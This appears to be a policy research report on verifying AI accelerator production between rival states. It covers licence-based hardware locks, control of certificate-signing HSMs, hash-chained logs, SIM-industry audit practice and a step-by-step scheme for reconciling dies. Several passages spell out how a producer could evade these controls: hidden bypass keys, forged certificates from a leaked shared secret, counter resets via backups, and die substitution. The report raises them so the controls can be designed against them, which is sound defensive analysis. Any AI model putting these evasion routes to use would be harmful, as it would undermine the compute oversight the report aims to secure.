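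Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. To use a stolen chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The design, which so far exists only on paper, mainly aims to stop a well-funded group, such as a secret billion-dollar project, from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Petrie treats defending against a state with physical access as a more ambitious goal.

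If a block repeated a nonce, an old licence would work again. Petrie puts the chance that a new nonce matches one from an earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion earlier licences. That total should be 3.65 trillion, because the calculation multiplies 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences a day and five years. The chance is then about 10⁻²⁶. The printed figures are right for 10,000 blocks per chip. Even with 36 trillion nonces, the chance of any repeat among them is only about two in a trillion, and one repeat would let one block run without a new licence for one licence period.

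These estimates assume that the nonces are random. Because random number generators are hard to verify, Petrie suggests that some blocks instead combine a block number with a permanent count of the licences used. Counting five years of daily licences would take about 2,000 write-once bits per block. Other blocks could store a secret shared with the authoriser instead of using public-key cryptography. Someone would have to write those secrets in the factory, so inspectors would have to supervise the writing of thousands of them in each chip.

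The main design also doesn't identify the chip, because a licence is valid for a nonce, whichever chip produced it. An owner could submit a hidden chip's nonces as if they came from a registered one. If the authoriser signed only as many licences as the registered chips needed, a hidden chip could run only while a registered one was idle. But chips need new licences after every restart, so an owner could report false restarts to get extra licences. A device key would help by connecting each licence to a registry entry, provided the chip used the key to sign its own nonces and no others.

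### A producer that activates its own chips

The main objection to all these locks is that the producer designs them. Koontz (2008), in *Unique locks on microchips could reduce hardware piracy*, raised an early version of this objection to EPIC, which seemed to depend on a pirate having no access to design, fabrication or testing. A rival state may control all three. It could wire a second public key into every block, add a hidden command that fills the allowance, or route some data around the blocks. The chips would then stop correctly in front of inspectors but run without licences elsewhere.

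The most direct way to check for a bypass is to review the chip's design. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that every computing and data path passes through several security blocks. Auditors would need to see the full layout, which is a valuable trade secret, because a bypass might be anywhere on the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the control logic in dedicated blocks that the designer can publish. They also caution that deep integration makes outside audits harder, which is a problem for a proposal whose strength comes from spreading thousands of blocks through the chip. Software could probably trace most of the paths automatically, but both sides would have to trust the computer that ran it.

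Inspectors would also need to check that the factory built the design they reviewed. Petrie recommends taking apart a random sample of chips and imaging them. Chips from the same masks share the same circuit, so even a few samples could expose a change to the masks. Finding a small number of altered chips in a large batch is harder. Inspectors who sample 1 percent at random have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of 100 altered chips, and a 99 percent chance if there are 500. Imaging is also slow. Baker and colleagues say modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and they list faster scanning as a research need. Sampling would also miss any chips that the producer makes elsewhere and never presents to inspectors.

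A third safeguard is to share control of activation. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use the licence-signing key. If the producer, the inspecting side and a neutral party each held a share of the key and any two could sign, the producer couldn't issue licences alone. But a producer with a hidden way to activate chips wouldn't need a signature, so shared control can't replace design review and imaging.

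The objection is weak when a designer audits its own contractor, because the designer wants the lock to work. The lock can also stop smugglers who steal honestly built chips. Until inspectors in a rival's factory have reviewed the design and imaged samples, they should count dies as if there were no lock.

### The risk of being denied activation

The producer, by contrast, worries that the inspecting side will use the lock against it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes time-limited licences as a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt AI development on chips already in use. The authority could refuse renewals because of current risk levels, legal status or failure to follow safety rules. A state that depends on those chips might fear that its rival could use this power to shut down its data centers during a crisis. Alkabani and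 Koushanfar's black holes raise the same concern, since they can also disable a chip remotely, and a designer can make the effect survive a restart.

Accidents could have the same result. If the authoriser lost every copy of its signing key, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends backups in several countries or regions and licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers if the network fails. These measures don't help if the authoriser deliberately refuses to issue licences, but the two-of-three rule does, because the producer and the neutral party could activate chips without the inspecting side. The inspecting side would lose its veto, so it would have to trust the neutral party not to side with the producer.

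Counter-based blocks have predictable future nonces, so the authoriser could also sign licences in advance and leave them with the neutral party, an option Petrie doesn't discuss. The neutral party could release them if the inspecting side refused licences without an agreed reason. Thirty days of daily licences for a chip with 10,000 blocks would take up about 19 megabytes, at 64 bytes per signature. This wouldn't work with random nonces, because nobody can sign one before the block generates it.

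The producer might also suspect that the security blocks are being used to spy, especially if the inspecting side designed them. Every renewal sends random-looking data out of the data center, which could conceal stolen information. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per renewal, while 10,000 blocks at 16 bytes each would bring it to 160 kilobytes.

Activating each chip once, at the factory, would avoid most of these problems. Blank chips would remain useless, and the inspecting side couldn't switch off chips already in service. But the inspecting side would lose the later control that operating licences provide. It could still delay new production by refusing to activate chips, so the producer would probably want the agreement to set a deadline for each activation and name someone who could approve it if the inspectors missed the deadline.

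## Controlling the equipment that signs chip certificates

Device certificates need a signature whether they lead to an activation key or only to a registry entry. Anyone who controls the endorsement key used to sign them can issue a valid certificate for a chip that inspectors never saw, or even for a laptop. The machine that holds this key therefore needs closer control than anything else on the test floor.

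### One request through the provisioning station

In OpenTitan's design, the provisioning station relies on two online services. One authenticates the local server and sends it the encrypted secrets it needs for signing. The other keeps a registry of finished certificates and publishes a list of those the designer has revoked. The local server runs only signed applications, so a technician can't simply install a different signing program.

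Suppose the die from lot A17, wafer 6, column 4, row 9 has generated its own device key, with public key 13. Its request takes this route:

1. The chip sends out its identifier, its public key and an authentication tag. It repeats the message continuously, so the tester doesn't have to catch it at an exact moment.
2. The tester passes the message to the server over the local network.
3. If the tag is valid, the HSM signs a certificate for public key 13.
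4. The server returns the certificate through the tester in one-kilobyte pieces, and the chip checks and stores it.
5. Once the chip has passed its final check, the server sends a copy of the certificate to the registry.

The copy may arrive late. OpenTitan allows for unreliable connections by requiring the server to hold messages until the network recovers. A missing registry entry could therefore result from a network delay, and inspectors would need the station's own log to check.

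Caliptra's sequence is similar, but CHIPS Alliance puts the signing authority behind an HSM on an isolated manufacturing network. Each chip has two certificates, one for an elliptic-curve key and one for a newer type of key meant to withstand quantum computers, so an inspector who counted signatures would count every chip twice. Caliptra's fuses also have 16 bytes for the manufacturing HSM's identifier, which could help trace a suspicious chip to the station that certified it.

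### How the HSM recognises a real chip

The tag in step 1 is a message authentication code (MAC). Suppose the chip and the HSM share the secret numbers 3 and 5, the chip's identifier is 4 and its public key is 13. The chip multiplies the identifier by 3 and the public key by 5, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 17. The sum is 12 + 65 = 77, so the tag is 9.

Now a dishonest tester replaces public key 13 with 16, whose private half is on a laptop. The HSM computes 12 + 80 = 92, which leaves 7, so the old tag of 9 fails. But anyone who knows the numbers 3 and 5 can compute the 7 as easily as the HSM can. (In this toy version, a few recorded tags would also reveal the secret. A proper MAC prevents that.)

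The shared secret is the weak point of both open-source designs. Anyone who has it could obtain certificates for any number of keys that exist only in software, without stealing the endorsement key or breaking into the HSM. CHIPS Alliance treats the security of the provisioning infrastructure as outside the scope of its guide, so each chipmaker has to decide how to protect the secret.

OpenTitan's injection protocol, read literally, has another gap. The tester asks the server to check the tag, then stops the process if the check fails. Since OpenTitan doesn't trust the tester, the HSM itself would have to withhold the certificate.

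A signature can replace the shared secret. Microchip, an American chipmaker, sells FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the customer configures after manufacture. *SPPS Protocols*, a Microchip paper, says the larger models already have a certified factory key pair, and an HSM at the customer's contractor checks that certificate before it accepts the chip's public key. The contractor then has no secret it could use to make up a chip that doesn't exist. However, the factory certificate also has to be signed, so the signing equipment has to be controlled at an earlier test floor. Microsemi, which Microchip later bought, announced that it used certified HSMs to install factory keys and certificates during wafer sort and package testing (EEJournal, 2016).

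For supervised provisioning, having inspectors write a separate value into each die at wafer probe looks better than either method. A leaked value could be used to get at most one certificate, and the die it came from could no longer get its own, whereas a leaked common secret could be used to get any number of certificates.

Inspectors should also find out what the station does with a chip that fails the authenticity check, because the documents may not settle it. According to Microchip's *Production*, a failed check stops the programming, but *SPPS Protocols* mentions only a warning. Putting a fake chip in the socket would show whether programming stops.

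### Who holds the endorsement key

Usually, only the producer holds the endorsement key that signs chip certificates. If the producer is also the party under inspection, it could certify keys held on a laptop instead of in a chip, give one chip two identities, or certify chips from a factory that inspectors don't know about. Inspectors could object, but they couldn't block any certificates.

If the inspecting side alone held the signing key, it could stop shipments by refusing to sign. It could also certify a key on its own computer as belonging to one of the producer's chips, then claim to have discovered an undeclared accelerator. Impersonating a trusted accelerator would be more valuable, because some owners of AI models will send them only to chips that pass attestation, and a forged identity might be enough to receive a model.

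| Endorsement key | What the producer could forge | What the inspector could forge | Who could block a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer's alone | Any certificate | Nothing | The producer |
| Inspector's alone | Only a certificate whose false request passes the inspector's checks | Any certificate | The inspector, or the producer by withholding the chip |
| Two signatures, both required | Only a certificate whose false request passes the inspector's checks | Only a certificate whose false request passes the producer's checks | Either |

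Between rivals, requiring both signatures is the only one of these arrangements that neither side could easily abuse alone. In the simplest version, each side issues a certificate that names the same chip and public key. The Open Compute Project's specification already allows a second party to certify a device, so this wouldn't need new cryptography. Everyone who checks a chip would have to require both certificates, because a verifier that accepts either one would be trusting a single party.

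Requiring two signatures doesn't prevent deception, because the inspector's HSM will sign a public key from a laptop instead of a chip if the producer sends it with a correct tag. The second signature adds only as much assurance as the inspector's own connection to the chip provides.

Revocation is a less obvious way to block chips. If either side could cancel its own signature, it could invalidate the chips' identities years after delivery, along with any licences that depended on them. The producer would probably insist that revocation also require both sides' agreement, or review by a neutral party. Both sides would also want deadlines for vetoing new certificates, as with activation.

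A designer auditing its own contractor can put its own HSM in the contractor's building and keep sole control of the key, so it doesn't need any of this.

### Quorums and key ceremonies

Even within one side, no single person should be able to use the endorsement key. Under a quorum rule, the HSM accepts an administrator's command only when enough authorised people, such as three out of five, present their cards. Microchip's *HSM Security Environment* includes this as an option. Rambus' *CryptoManager Infrastructure for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2015), a data brief on a competing provisioning product, describes quorums for granting and delegating privileges.

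Suppose two rivals share an HSM and each holds three cards. If any three cards can authorize an operation, either side can act alone. If the HSM requires any four, a side with all three of its own cards needs only one person from the other side, whom it might bribe or threaten. Requiring two cards from each side would be safer. With two separate HSMs, each side can set its own quorum without negotiating a common one.

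The endorsement key is created at a key ceremony, a scripted and recorded session in front of witnesses. The *Security Accreditation Scheme* (2023) from the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, sets detailed rules for factories that make SIM cards. Under these rules, a key may be readable only inside an HSM. Outside the HSM, the key must be encrypted or split into at least two parts, each with its own custodian. The custodians destroy the parts after loading the key. Nearly all key management requires two people, and auditors can ask the factory to perform a dummy ceremony while they watch.

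The GSMA also says that nobody should archive a certificate authority's private signing key or leave it with a third party. An AI chip agreement could follow that rule without much risk, because losing an endorsement key would only interrupt production until the parties held another ceremony. Existing certificates would remain valid. Losing the key that signs operating licences, by contrast, could eventually stop every chip.

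The GSMA's requirement that HSMs be certified to level 3 of FIPS 140-2 would not transfer so easily, because the American and Canadian governments jointly run the programme that issues the certificates. (Certificates under that version were due to move to a historical list in September 2026, when a newer version took over.) Neither a Chinese producer nor American inspectors would have much reason to trust an HSM just because the other country's government had approved it.

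### Limits that the operator can't reset

Starting a production order requires a quorum, and a limit controls how many certificates the order can produce. The closest commercial example is Microchip's system for programming FPGAs at a contractor's site. Microchip's *Secure Production Programming Solution (SPPS) User Guide* (2025) describes that site as untrusted and the system as designed to prevent overbuilding, which is when a contractor makes more units than the customer ordered. These are the vendor's own claims.

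The customer prepares the order on its own HSM and attaches a ticket that sets the maximum number of devices and works only in one specific HSM at the contractor's site. For each FPGA, the contractor's HSM produces an authorisation code containing the key that decrypts the customer's design, encrypted so that only that FPGA can read it. The FPGA erases the key after programming. The contractor can't reuse a code on another device, so it needs a new one from the HSM each time. The HSM lowers a counter with each code and stops producing codes when the counter reaches zero.

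Microchip keeps the counter inside the HSM, where restoring a backup can't overwrite it. An HSM has little memory, so Microchip's stores most of its data in encrypted form on the computer next to it. If the counter were there too, an operator could copy the encrypted files in the morning, program 500 devices and restore the files in the evening to reset the count. Encryption wouldn't prevent this, because the morning's files are genuine.

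When an order ends early, the HSM deletes the ticket and produces a proof of deletion, which the customer's HSM can check. Otherwise the contractor could save the unused allowance for later.

An inspector could take the customer's role in this system. In the two-step method, the limit would be the number of working dies on the inspectors' list from wafer probe. Suppose the list has 10,000 working dies, and the parties allow 100 extra certificates for chips that fail after signing. If only 40 fail, the other 60 certificates could go to laptops or undeclared chips. Each replacement should therefore require the failed chip in exchange. The GSMA has a similar rule for SIM cards. Before a factory makes a replacement, two people must see that the rejected card has been disabled, and the factory must mark it.

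The limit also has to be compulsory. According to Microchip's *Job Preparation*, the customer can leave overbuild protection off for any ticket. In a supervised station, turning it off should require a quorum from each side. Even a perfect limit covers only certificates, so a producer could make blank chips without the counter recording them.

### A log that both sides keep

A log links the count to individual chips. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, forming a hash chain that makes deletions visible. In this worked example, the fingerprint is the remainder when the sum of the chip's identifier, its public key and 10 times the previous fingerprint is divided by 97. Real logs use a cryptographic hash function, which makes it impractical to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

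| Entry | Chip | Public key | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 7 | 16 | 17 | 96 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 96 | 7 |

If the producer deletes entry 2 to hide the certificate for chip 7, the break is obvious because entry 3 still refers to fingerprint 96, while the entry now above it has fingerprint 17. A careful producer would recalculate entry 3. Chip 9 would then directly follow chip 4, and the sum for its fingerprint would be 170 + 9 + 8 = 187, which leaves a remainder of 90. This shorter log has no internal break, so the inspectors would detect the deletion only because the last fingerprint in their copy is 7 instead of 90.

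Both sides therefore need to keep copies of the log, or at least its latest fingerprint. If someone deletes entry 3, the change is even easier to overlook, because the first two entries remain correct without recalculation. The HSM's counter provides a separate check, since it would show three certificates while the log shows two.

Neither check works if the HSM can sign without writing to the log. The HSM should sign and log in a single internal operation, so that no certificate comes out until its log entry exists. The log also shouldn't contain device secrets. A producer may object even to logging identifiers, because wafer positions reveal yields. The station could instead log a hash of each identifier mixed with a random number, and the producer would disclose the identifier and random number for the entries that inspectors choose to examine.

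### Vendors' systems and site audits

Rambus, an American company that sells chip technology, offers a provisioning system that separates headquarters from the factory more clearly. An offline computer authorises all provisioning and signs the instructions. A control centre sends these instructions to factory servers, each with an HSM, and the servers return signed and encrypted logs. The 2015 brief claims that the system protects against "manufacturing overruns". Rambus' *Secure Key Provisioning* says the system checks for duplicated keys at the chipmaker's data centre and again at the factory.

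Rambus says in *CryptoManager Provisioning* that its system secures more than 2 billion devices a year. If so, controls of this kind can run at volumes far above those of AI accelerators. But this is a vendor's claim, and it isn't evidence that the system could resist a state. Rambus also presents the fact that only the chip company knows the injected keys as an advantage. For an inspector whose adversary is the chip company, this is a weakness, because that company holds a copy of every device's key. The logs have a similar problem, since encryption prevents the factory from reading them but not the chipmaker.

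Site audits check whether people follow the rules around such machines. The GSMA's audits cover factories that personalise SIM cards, meaning that they write individual keys and data into them. Specialist companies do the work over several days, usually in one visit, according to GSMA's *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (2023). (UICC is the technical name for the chip card in a phone.) They read documents, interview staff and run tests. The auditors check that:

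- the factory accounts for every card it makes, rejects or destroys;
- two people count the cards before personalisation, or each counts them separately;
- the staff who process the data can't edit the log;
- cameras record the final count and the sealing of each box, and the factory keeps the recordings for 90 days where the law allows.

In one exception to its rules, the GSMA lets a SIM card factory start from the number of good chip modules that the supplier reports for each reel, because the small modules are hard to count. The factory has little reason to doubt that number, but inspectors of AI chips can't start from a supplier's count, because the supplier is the party they are checking.

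The GSMA enforces its site accreditation scheme through certificates. In a reply published by Security Explorations, a security research firm, the GSMA says accreditation is mandatory for makers of embedded SIMs that want a GSMA certificate. Without that certificate, a factory can't issue device certificates that the GSMA's system will trust. An agreement on AI chips could similarly have verifiers reject chips from stations that fail an audit. Anyone relying on an accreditation has to check what it covers, because the GSMA's *SAS-UP Scope Definitions* (2023) lists data generation, personalisation, certificate management and packaging as separate areas.

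Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, also covers production sites. For smart-card chips, the laboratory evaluating the product normally visits the sites where staff design, make and test it, and checks physical access, staff vetting and the protection of design data. A site can also get its own certificate, which laboratories can then use in evaluating several products. Around thirty countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, but generally only up to the second of seven assurance levels, and the security of development and production sites becomes a requirement only at the third. European countries recognise certificates at higher levels among themselves, but many friendly governments have not agreed to accept each other's site audits automatically.

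Both schemes assume that the site's owner wants to pass honestly and will keep following the rules after the auditors leave. They are useful guides to what to check, but auditors who visit periodically can't establish what a hostile producer's signing machine did between visits.

### The theft of SIM keys

A state that wants secret keys may try to steal them from the company that supplies them. In February 2015, the news site The Intercept published documents from Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor. They described a joint British and American intelligence operation against Gemalto, then the largest maker of SIM cards and also the maker of Estonia's identity cards. The agencies wanted the secret key in each SIM card, which protects calls and data between the phone and the network. They searched employees' communications for files of keys being sent to mobile operators.

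Gemalto replied six days after the report, saying it had detected sophisticated attacks in 2010 and 2011 and had reasonable grounds to believe the operation probably took place. It maintained that the attackers had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It said it already used a secure transfer system with most customers by 2010, so only rare exceptions to that system could have led to theft. It added that stolen keys would have exposed only older 2G networks.

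Outsiders can't check most of this reply, and Gemalto had a commercial interest in limiting the damage. Six days was also a short time to investigate attacks that were several years old. But both the company and the leaked documents describe attackers targeting keys in transit, so better locks on the machines that personalised the cards wouldn't have stopped them.

Mobile networks need a copy of each SIM's key, so those keys have to travel between sites. An AI chip that generates its own device key avoids this, but other secrets still travel. OpenTitan's station can upload the unlock codes for a whole batch of dies, and the online service sends the server its signing secrets. Microchip supplies customers of its smaller FPGAs with a database of keys derived from the factory keys. The companies encrypt all of these, but a file with the MAC secret would be worth more to a thief than any single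 chip's key. Inspectors should therefore ask for a list of every secret that leaves an HSM and where it goes.

### Trusting a machine that the other side has handled

Microchip partly solves the problem of trusting an HSM in someone else's building. The HSM's maker supplies a signed file for each unit, which the customer uses to check that a key came from a genuine HSM. The keys also work only with firmware that has the right signature. But both checks rely on the HSM's maker and the firmware's author, and rival states may not agree on whom to trust in those roles.

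The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has long dealt with a similar problem. Some of the cameras and instruments it uses belong to the plant operator or the state, and it shares others with regional inspectors such as the European Union's. Sharing avoids the cost of installing two sets of equipment in a crowded plant. The agency must still be able to reach its own conclusions, so it typically seals the sensor in an enclosure that reveals tampering, has the equipment sign its data close to the sensor, and keeps control of the signing key. The other users can receive the same data but can't alter the agency's copy undetected.

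The nearest equivalent in a chip factory is the connection to the chip. Inspectors could seal their HSM, its cable and the electronics next to the socket in one enclosure. The equipment would sign a record of each exchange before it reached the producer's network, and both sides would get a copy.

A chip factory is a harder case in one respect, because a provisioning station writes to the product, whereas a nuclear detector only observes. A producer could reasonably fear that the inspector's equipment would weaken a key or load something harmful into the chip. The producer would want to examine the equipment before use and would probably refuse to let it leave afterwards, in case it had recorded trade secrets.

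Russia, the United States and the IAEA had to address both concerns between 1996 and 2002, when they worked on instruments to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. The plutonium's owner needed assurance that the instrument wouldn't reveal the weapon's design, and the IAEA needed assurance that the reading was true. They developed prototypes but never used them for routine inspections.

Arms control researchers have proposed random selection as a partial solution. For example, the producer could supply ten identical HSMs. The inspectors would pick one at random for the factory and take apart three of the others, none of which would have been exposed to any secrets. If the producer has rigged two of the ten, the chance that one goes into use and the inspectors don't take apart the other is about 13 percent. Rigging any other number gives the producer a lower chance of success. This assumes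 that the inspectors recognise a rigged HSM when they take it apart, and that nobody can alter or swap the chosen one later.

Having each side sign the certificate with its own HSM avoids much of the problem, because each side has to trust only its own machine with its key. The inspecting side's HSM would still spend months in a building that the producer controls. It should erase its key if someone opens it, though a state laboratory might be able to prevent that. Keeping the HSM abroad and sending it requests over a network would protect the key better, but certification would stop if the connection failed, and the isolated network that CHIPS Alliance describes would have to be opened to the outside.

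Even then, both HSMs would depend on the same socket, wiring and tester. If the inspectors don't control the connection from the chip to their HSM, they could sign a certificate for a key from a hidden computer instead of the chip.

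## Inspecting a production run from wafer arrival to shipment

Inspectors who control the socket and their own signing machine can check the chips that reach the provisioning station. But dies can go missing before they get there, and someone can swap finished chips afterwards. An inspection therefore has to follow every wafer in a lot from delivery to the sealed shipping box.

Published proposals call for such inspections without describing them in detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, and three include inspecting chip factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft treaty text under which monitors would follow new AI chips through fabrication, testing,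 packaging and assembly. Production would halt wherever monitoring wasn't feasible. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to a future annex.

The sequence below is a proposal for what such an annex might contain, based on arms control practice and the GSMA's rules for SIM card factories. It assumes a rival state's production line where identifiers are written at wafer probe, keys are installed at final test, and each side has its own HSM.

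### The inspection sequence

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that demonstrates a state's compliance may also make the state less secure. The secrets in a chip factory include circuit layouts, test programs and yields, so each step needs a limit on what inspectors see.

| Step | What inspectors see | What stays hidden | What stops the run |
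|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Declaration of the lot | Lot number, product, wafer count, dies per wafer and planned route | Prices, contracts and expected yield | Wafers that arrive without a declaration |
| 2. Seals and station software | Seal numbers, the provisioning software and a fingerprint of the test program | The rest of the test program | A broken seal or a wrong fingerprint |
| 3. Count of incoming dies | Images that show dies but not circuits, then a pass or fail for each die | Measurements and reasons for failure | A missing or extra wafer or die |
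| 4. Provisioning | The socket, the chip's messages and their own HSM's log | Device secrets and test patterns | A request for an identifier that isn't on the list or already has a certificate |
| 5. Challenge of each finished chip | The chip's answer, identifier and lifecycle state | Firmware code, apart from its fingerprint | An answer signed with another chip's key |
| 6. Reconciliation | What happened to each die and certificate | Causes of failure | A die or certificate that nobody can account for |
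| 7. Destruction of rejects | Rejects entering the machine and fragments leaving it | Circuits in the fragments, which stay on site | Fewer rejects than the records show |
| 8. Sealing of the shipment | The final count, the boxes and their seals | Delivery terms | A box whose contents don't match its list |

The producer should file the declaration before the wafers arrive, so it can't adjust the numbers to fit the result. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, and similar notice here would let inspectors plan their work. The declaration must also define what counts as a die. The edge of a round wafer contains incomplete dies, and without an agreed map of the wafer, the producer could report a few good dies as incomplete.

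Inspectors should check the station software at the start and end of each run and after every restart, because someone could replace it between checks. They also need spare equipment on site, because a broken camera would otherwise halt production or leave a gap in the record. The US Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, part of a 1991 nuclear arms treaty, gives the inspecting side the right to install its own monitoring equipment at certain plants and store spare parts there.

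GSMA's *FS.18 SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines* (2023) warns that uncontrolled items in a production area can undermine counts, by accident or on purpose. It recommends checking quantities before new items come in and using locked trolleys or sealed boxes between steps. For accelerators, the most dangerous items are other dies of the same design, because the producer could use one to replace a die it had diverted.

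The GSMA documents a process for some embedded SIMs that is similar to the two-step method at the provisioning station, where a secret is written at wafer probe and checked at final test. These SIMs also get their credentials in two steps, which different companies may carry out. The hardware credentials can be loaded into a chip only once. The company doing the second step may load its own credentials only into chips it has authenticated, and only if the first step took place at a certified site.

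An inspector standing beside the station can't see where a key comes from, as the Estonian case showed. The inspector there mostly watches for physical irregularities, such as an extra cable, an open panel or a package that goes back into the socket. Anything the inspector can't see has to be checked using the recorded messages and the inspectors' HSM.

The final challenge takes place after the last test, in a socket the inspectors control, because someone could have swapped chips since provisioning. If each challenge takes 30 seconds including handling, 400 packages take three hours and 20 minutes. A package that gives no answer may be broken, so it can go with the rejects while the run continues.

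### Reconciling one lot

Suppose we know that a lot contains 25 wafers with 60 dies each. Of the 1,500 dies, 600 fail at wafer probe. The other 900 go into 450 packages with two compute dies each. Assembly ruins 20 packages. The other 430 pass their scan tests, and the station gives each one a key. Then 30 packages fail the last test, and the remaining 400 ship.

The dies balance:

600 + (20 × 2) + (30 × 2) + (400 × 2) = 600 + 40 + 60 + 800 = 1,500

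The certificates need a separate balance. The station issued 430, of which 400 belong to shipped packages and 30 to packages that failed later. Those 30 certificates must be on the revocation list before the lot can close. If the station had installed keys after the last test, it would have issued only 400 certificates, and none would need to be revoked.

Suppose the inspectors find 580 probe rejects instead of 600. The sum becomes 580 + 40 + 60 + 800 = 1,480, so 20 dies are missing, enough for ten accelerators. The certificates still balance because the missing dies never reached the station. The table shows how other changes produce different gaps. Each row after the first changes one figure from the original example.

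| Figure changed | Dies accounted for | Certificates accounted for | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 of 1,500 | 430 of 430 | No visible gap |
| 580 probe rejects instead of 600 | 1,480 of 1,500 | 430 of 430 | 20 dies left without keys |
| 395 packages in the boxes instead of 400 | 1,490 of 1,500 | 425 of 430 | Five accelerators left with valid keys |
| 435 certificates on the HSM's counter instead of 430 | 1,500 of 1,500 | 430 of 435 | Five certificates have no known chip |

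A producer could secretly take 20 good dies and make the totals match by substituting 20 dead ones from another lot, so inspectors need to know which dies they are counting. They may be unable to read identifiers from dead dies, but the dies' positions can help identify them. During dicing, the dies usually sit on adhesive film, and a machine then picks off the good ones. The rejects stay on the film in their original wafer positions, so inspectors can compare them with the probe record and earlier images.

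Assembly losses are easier to invent. If the producer reported 30 ruined packages instead of 20 and shipped 390, the sum would still be 1,500 (600 + 60 + 60 + 780). The station's 420 certificates would balance too. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine the ruined packages and confirm that each contained two dies from the lot. An X-ray could count the pieces of silicon, but identifying them might require opening the package.

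None of these checks would reveal a 26th wafer that the producer never declared. Inspectors would have to look for that at the foundry.

The GSMA wants an independent review of a factory's records at the end of production, and strongly recommends interim checks. For accelerators, natural points for these checks are after wafer probe, after assembly and after the last test. Inspectors who discover a gap soon after it appears have fewer people to interview and less video to watch.

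Reconciliation does little to keep yields confidential. Anyone who knows that 25 wafers of 60 dies each produced 400 two-die packages can work out that 53 percent of the dies ended up in finished packages. The producer could still hide the losses at each step with a sealed counter that both sides had examined and that showed only whether the totals balanced. However, inspectors would need the detailed figures to investigate a mismatch, so the agreement would have to specify when the producer must disclose them.

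### Destroying rejects and sealing the shipment

Reconciliation should come before destruction, because nobody can recount fragments reliably. The safest rule is to treat broken, defective and surplus AI chips as functional until an official certificate confirms their destruction, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

The GSMA's rules for destroying rejects would transfer well to AI chips. Two employees from separate business areas count the rejects against the records just before destroying them, and the factory varies the pairs where it can. Both employees watch every item enter the machine, or they lock the items in a feeder that they can only open together. Cameras cover everything from the count to the destruction, and the employees check afterwards that nothing remains in the machine. The GSMA recommends destroying rejects regularly, for example daily or weekly, so that they don't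 pile up. In a supervised plant, one of the two people would come from the inspecting side.

The required fragment size would have to change. For SIM chips, the GSMA wants the active area cut to half its original size in at least one dimension. A cut through the middle of a two-die accelerator could pass between the dies and leave both intact, so the rule should require the machine to break every die. The producer may also want to recover the expensive memory stacks before destroying the accelerator. Scher and colleagues would prohibit salvage without specific permission, and inspectors who granted it would need to count the memory separately.

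Good packages go from the final challenge to the packing table, where cameras should record the count and sealing, as they do in SIM card factories. Under the GSMA's rules, staff normally count boxes instead of individual cards once each box has a tamper-evident seal. Sealed boxes that will wait more than 48 hours need separate storage with its own access control. For accelerators, each box should also have a signed list of the identifiers and public keys inside. Inspectors at the data center can check this list when they open the box.

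The seal shows whether someone opened the box, but it doesn't prevent theft. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it becomes easier to acquire chips outside an agreement, for example during transport, as the number needed for a violation falls. If a few dozen accelerators were enough for a violation, the loss of a single box could matter.

### Partly defective dies, samples, retests and returns

A producer can sell partly faulty dies as a cheaper model. Suppose 50 of the 600 probe rejects are usable this way. The balance then needs a separate entry for them, making it 550 + 50 + 40 + 60 + 800. The 50 dies should stay in a sealed store until they enter a declared lot of the cheaper product, and they should get keys like any other working die. The simplest rule is that any die that can compute must either receive a key or be destroyed.

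Some of the 30 packages that fail the last test may still have one good die, or two dies that work at a lower speed. If the producer sells such a package as a lower grade, the package can keep its key and the registry can record the new grade. Issuing a second certificate without cancelling the first would make one accelerator look like two.

Engineering samples are chips that the designer uses to find faults and develop software, often with test access open. Even a few are risky, because someone can use them to study how to defeat the controls. An agreement could limit the number of samples, register each one's location and set a date for its return or destruction. Samples with open test access should have certificates marked for testing only, so that a licence server or a data center verifier would reject them.

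Some chips are tested more than once, so there are more test results than chips. For example, a good package can fail in a dirty socket and pass after the socket is cleaned. Inspectors should therefore count distinct chip identifiers instead of test results. If provisioning is interrupted, the station should resume with the existing record instead of starting a new one. The GSMA treats resetting the production status of a finished SIM as a sensitive action that requires two people, because someone could use the reset to make a duplicate. The same rule would suit any reset of an accelerator's provisioning record.

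Returned chips bring valid keys back into the factory, so a producer could ship an old accelerator and keep a new one. The count would be right, and the old accelerator would pass its challenge, but its identifier wouldn't belong to the current lot. Returns should arrive through a separate entrance and go into a separate record. If an engineer must reopen test access to study a fault, the inspectors should first suspend the chip's certificate. A replacement is a new chip with a new key, and the returned chip should be destroyed unless the repair leaves its original identity intact.

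### Deciding when to stop

If a die is missing, the whole lot should wait until someone finds it. A broken seal, unexpected software or an answer with the wrong key is more serious, because it casts doubt on every certificate issued since the last successful check. In those cases, the inspectors' HSM should stop signing certificates for any lot at that station.

The GSMA's commercial rules are more tolerant. A factory has to track and report each discrepancy, but if nobody can resolve it, the factory assesses the risk, takes appropriate action and enters the case in a register. Between rivals, this tolerance could let small unexplained losses add up. A plant that lost two dies per lot and processed 1,000 lots a year would lose 2,000 dies, enough for 1,000 two-die accelerators. A yearly limit on unexplained losses would catch this where a per-lot limit might not.

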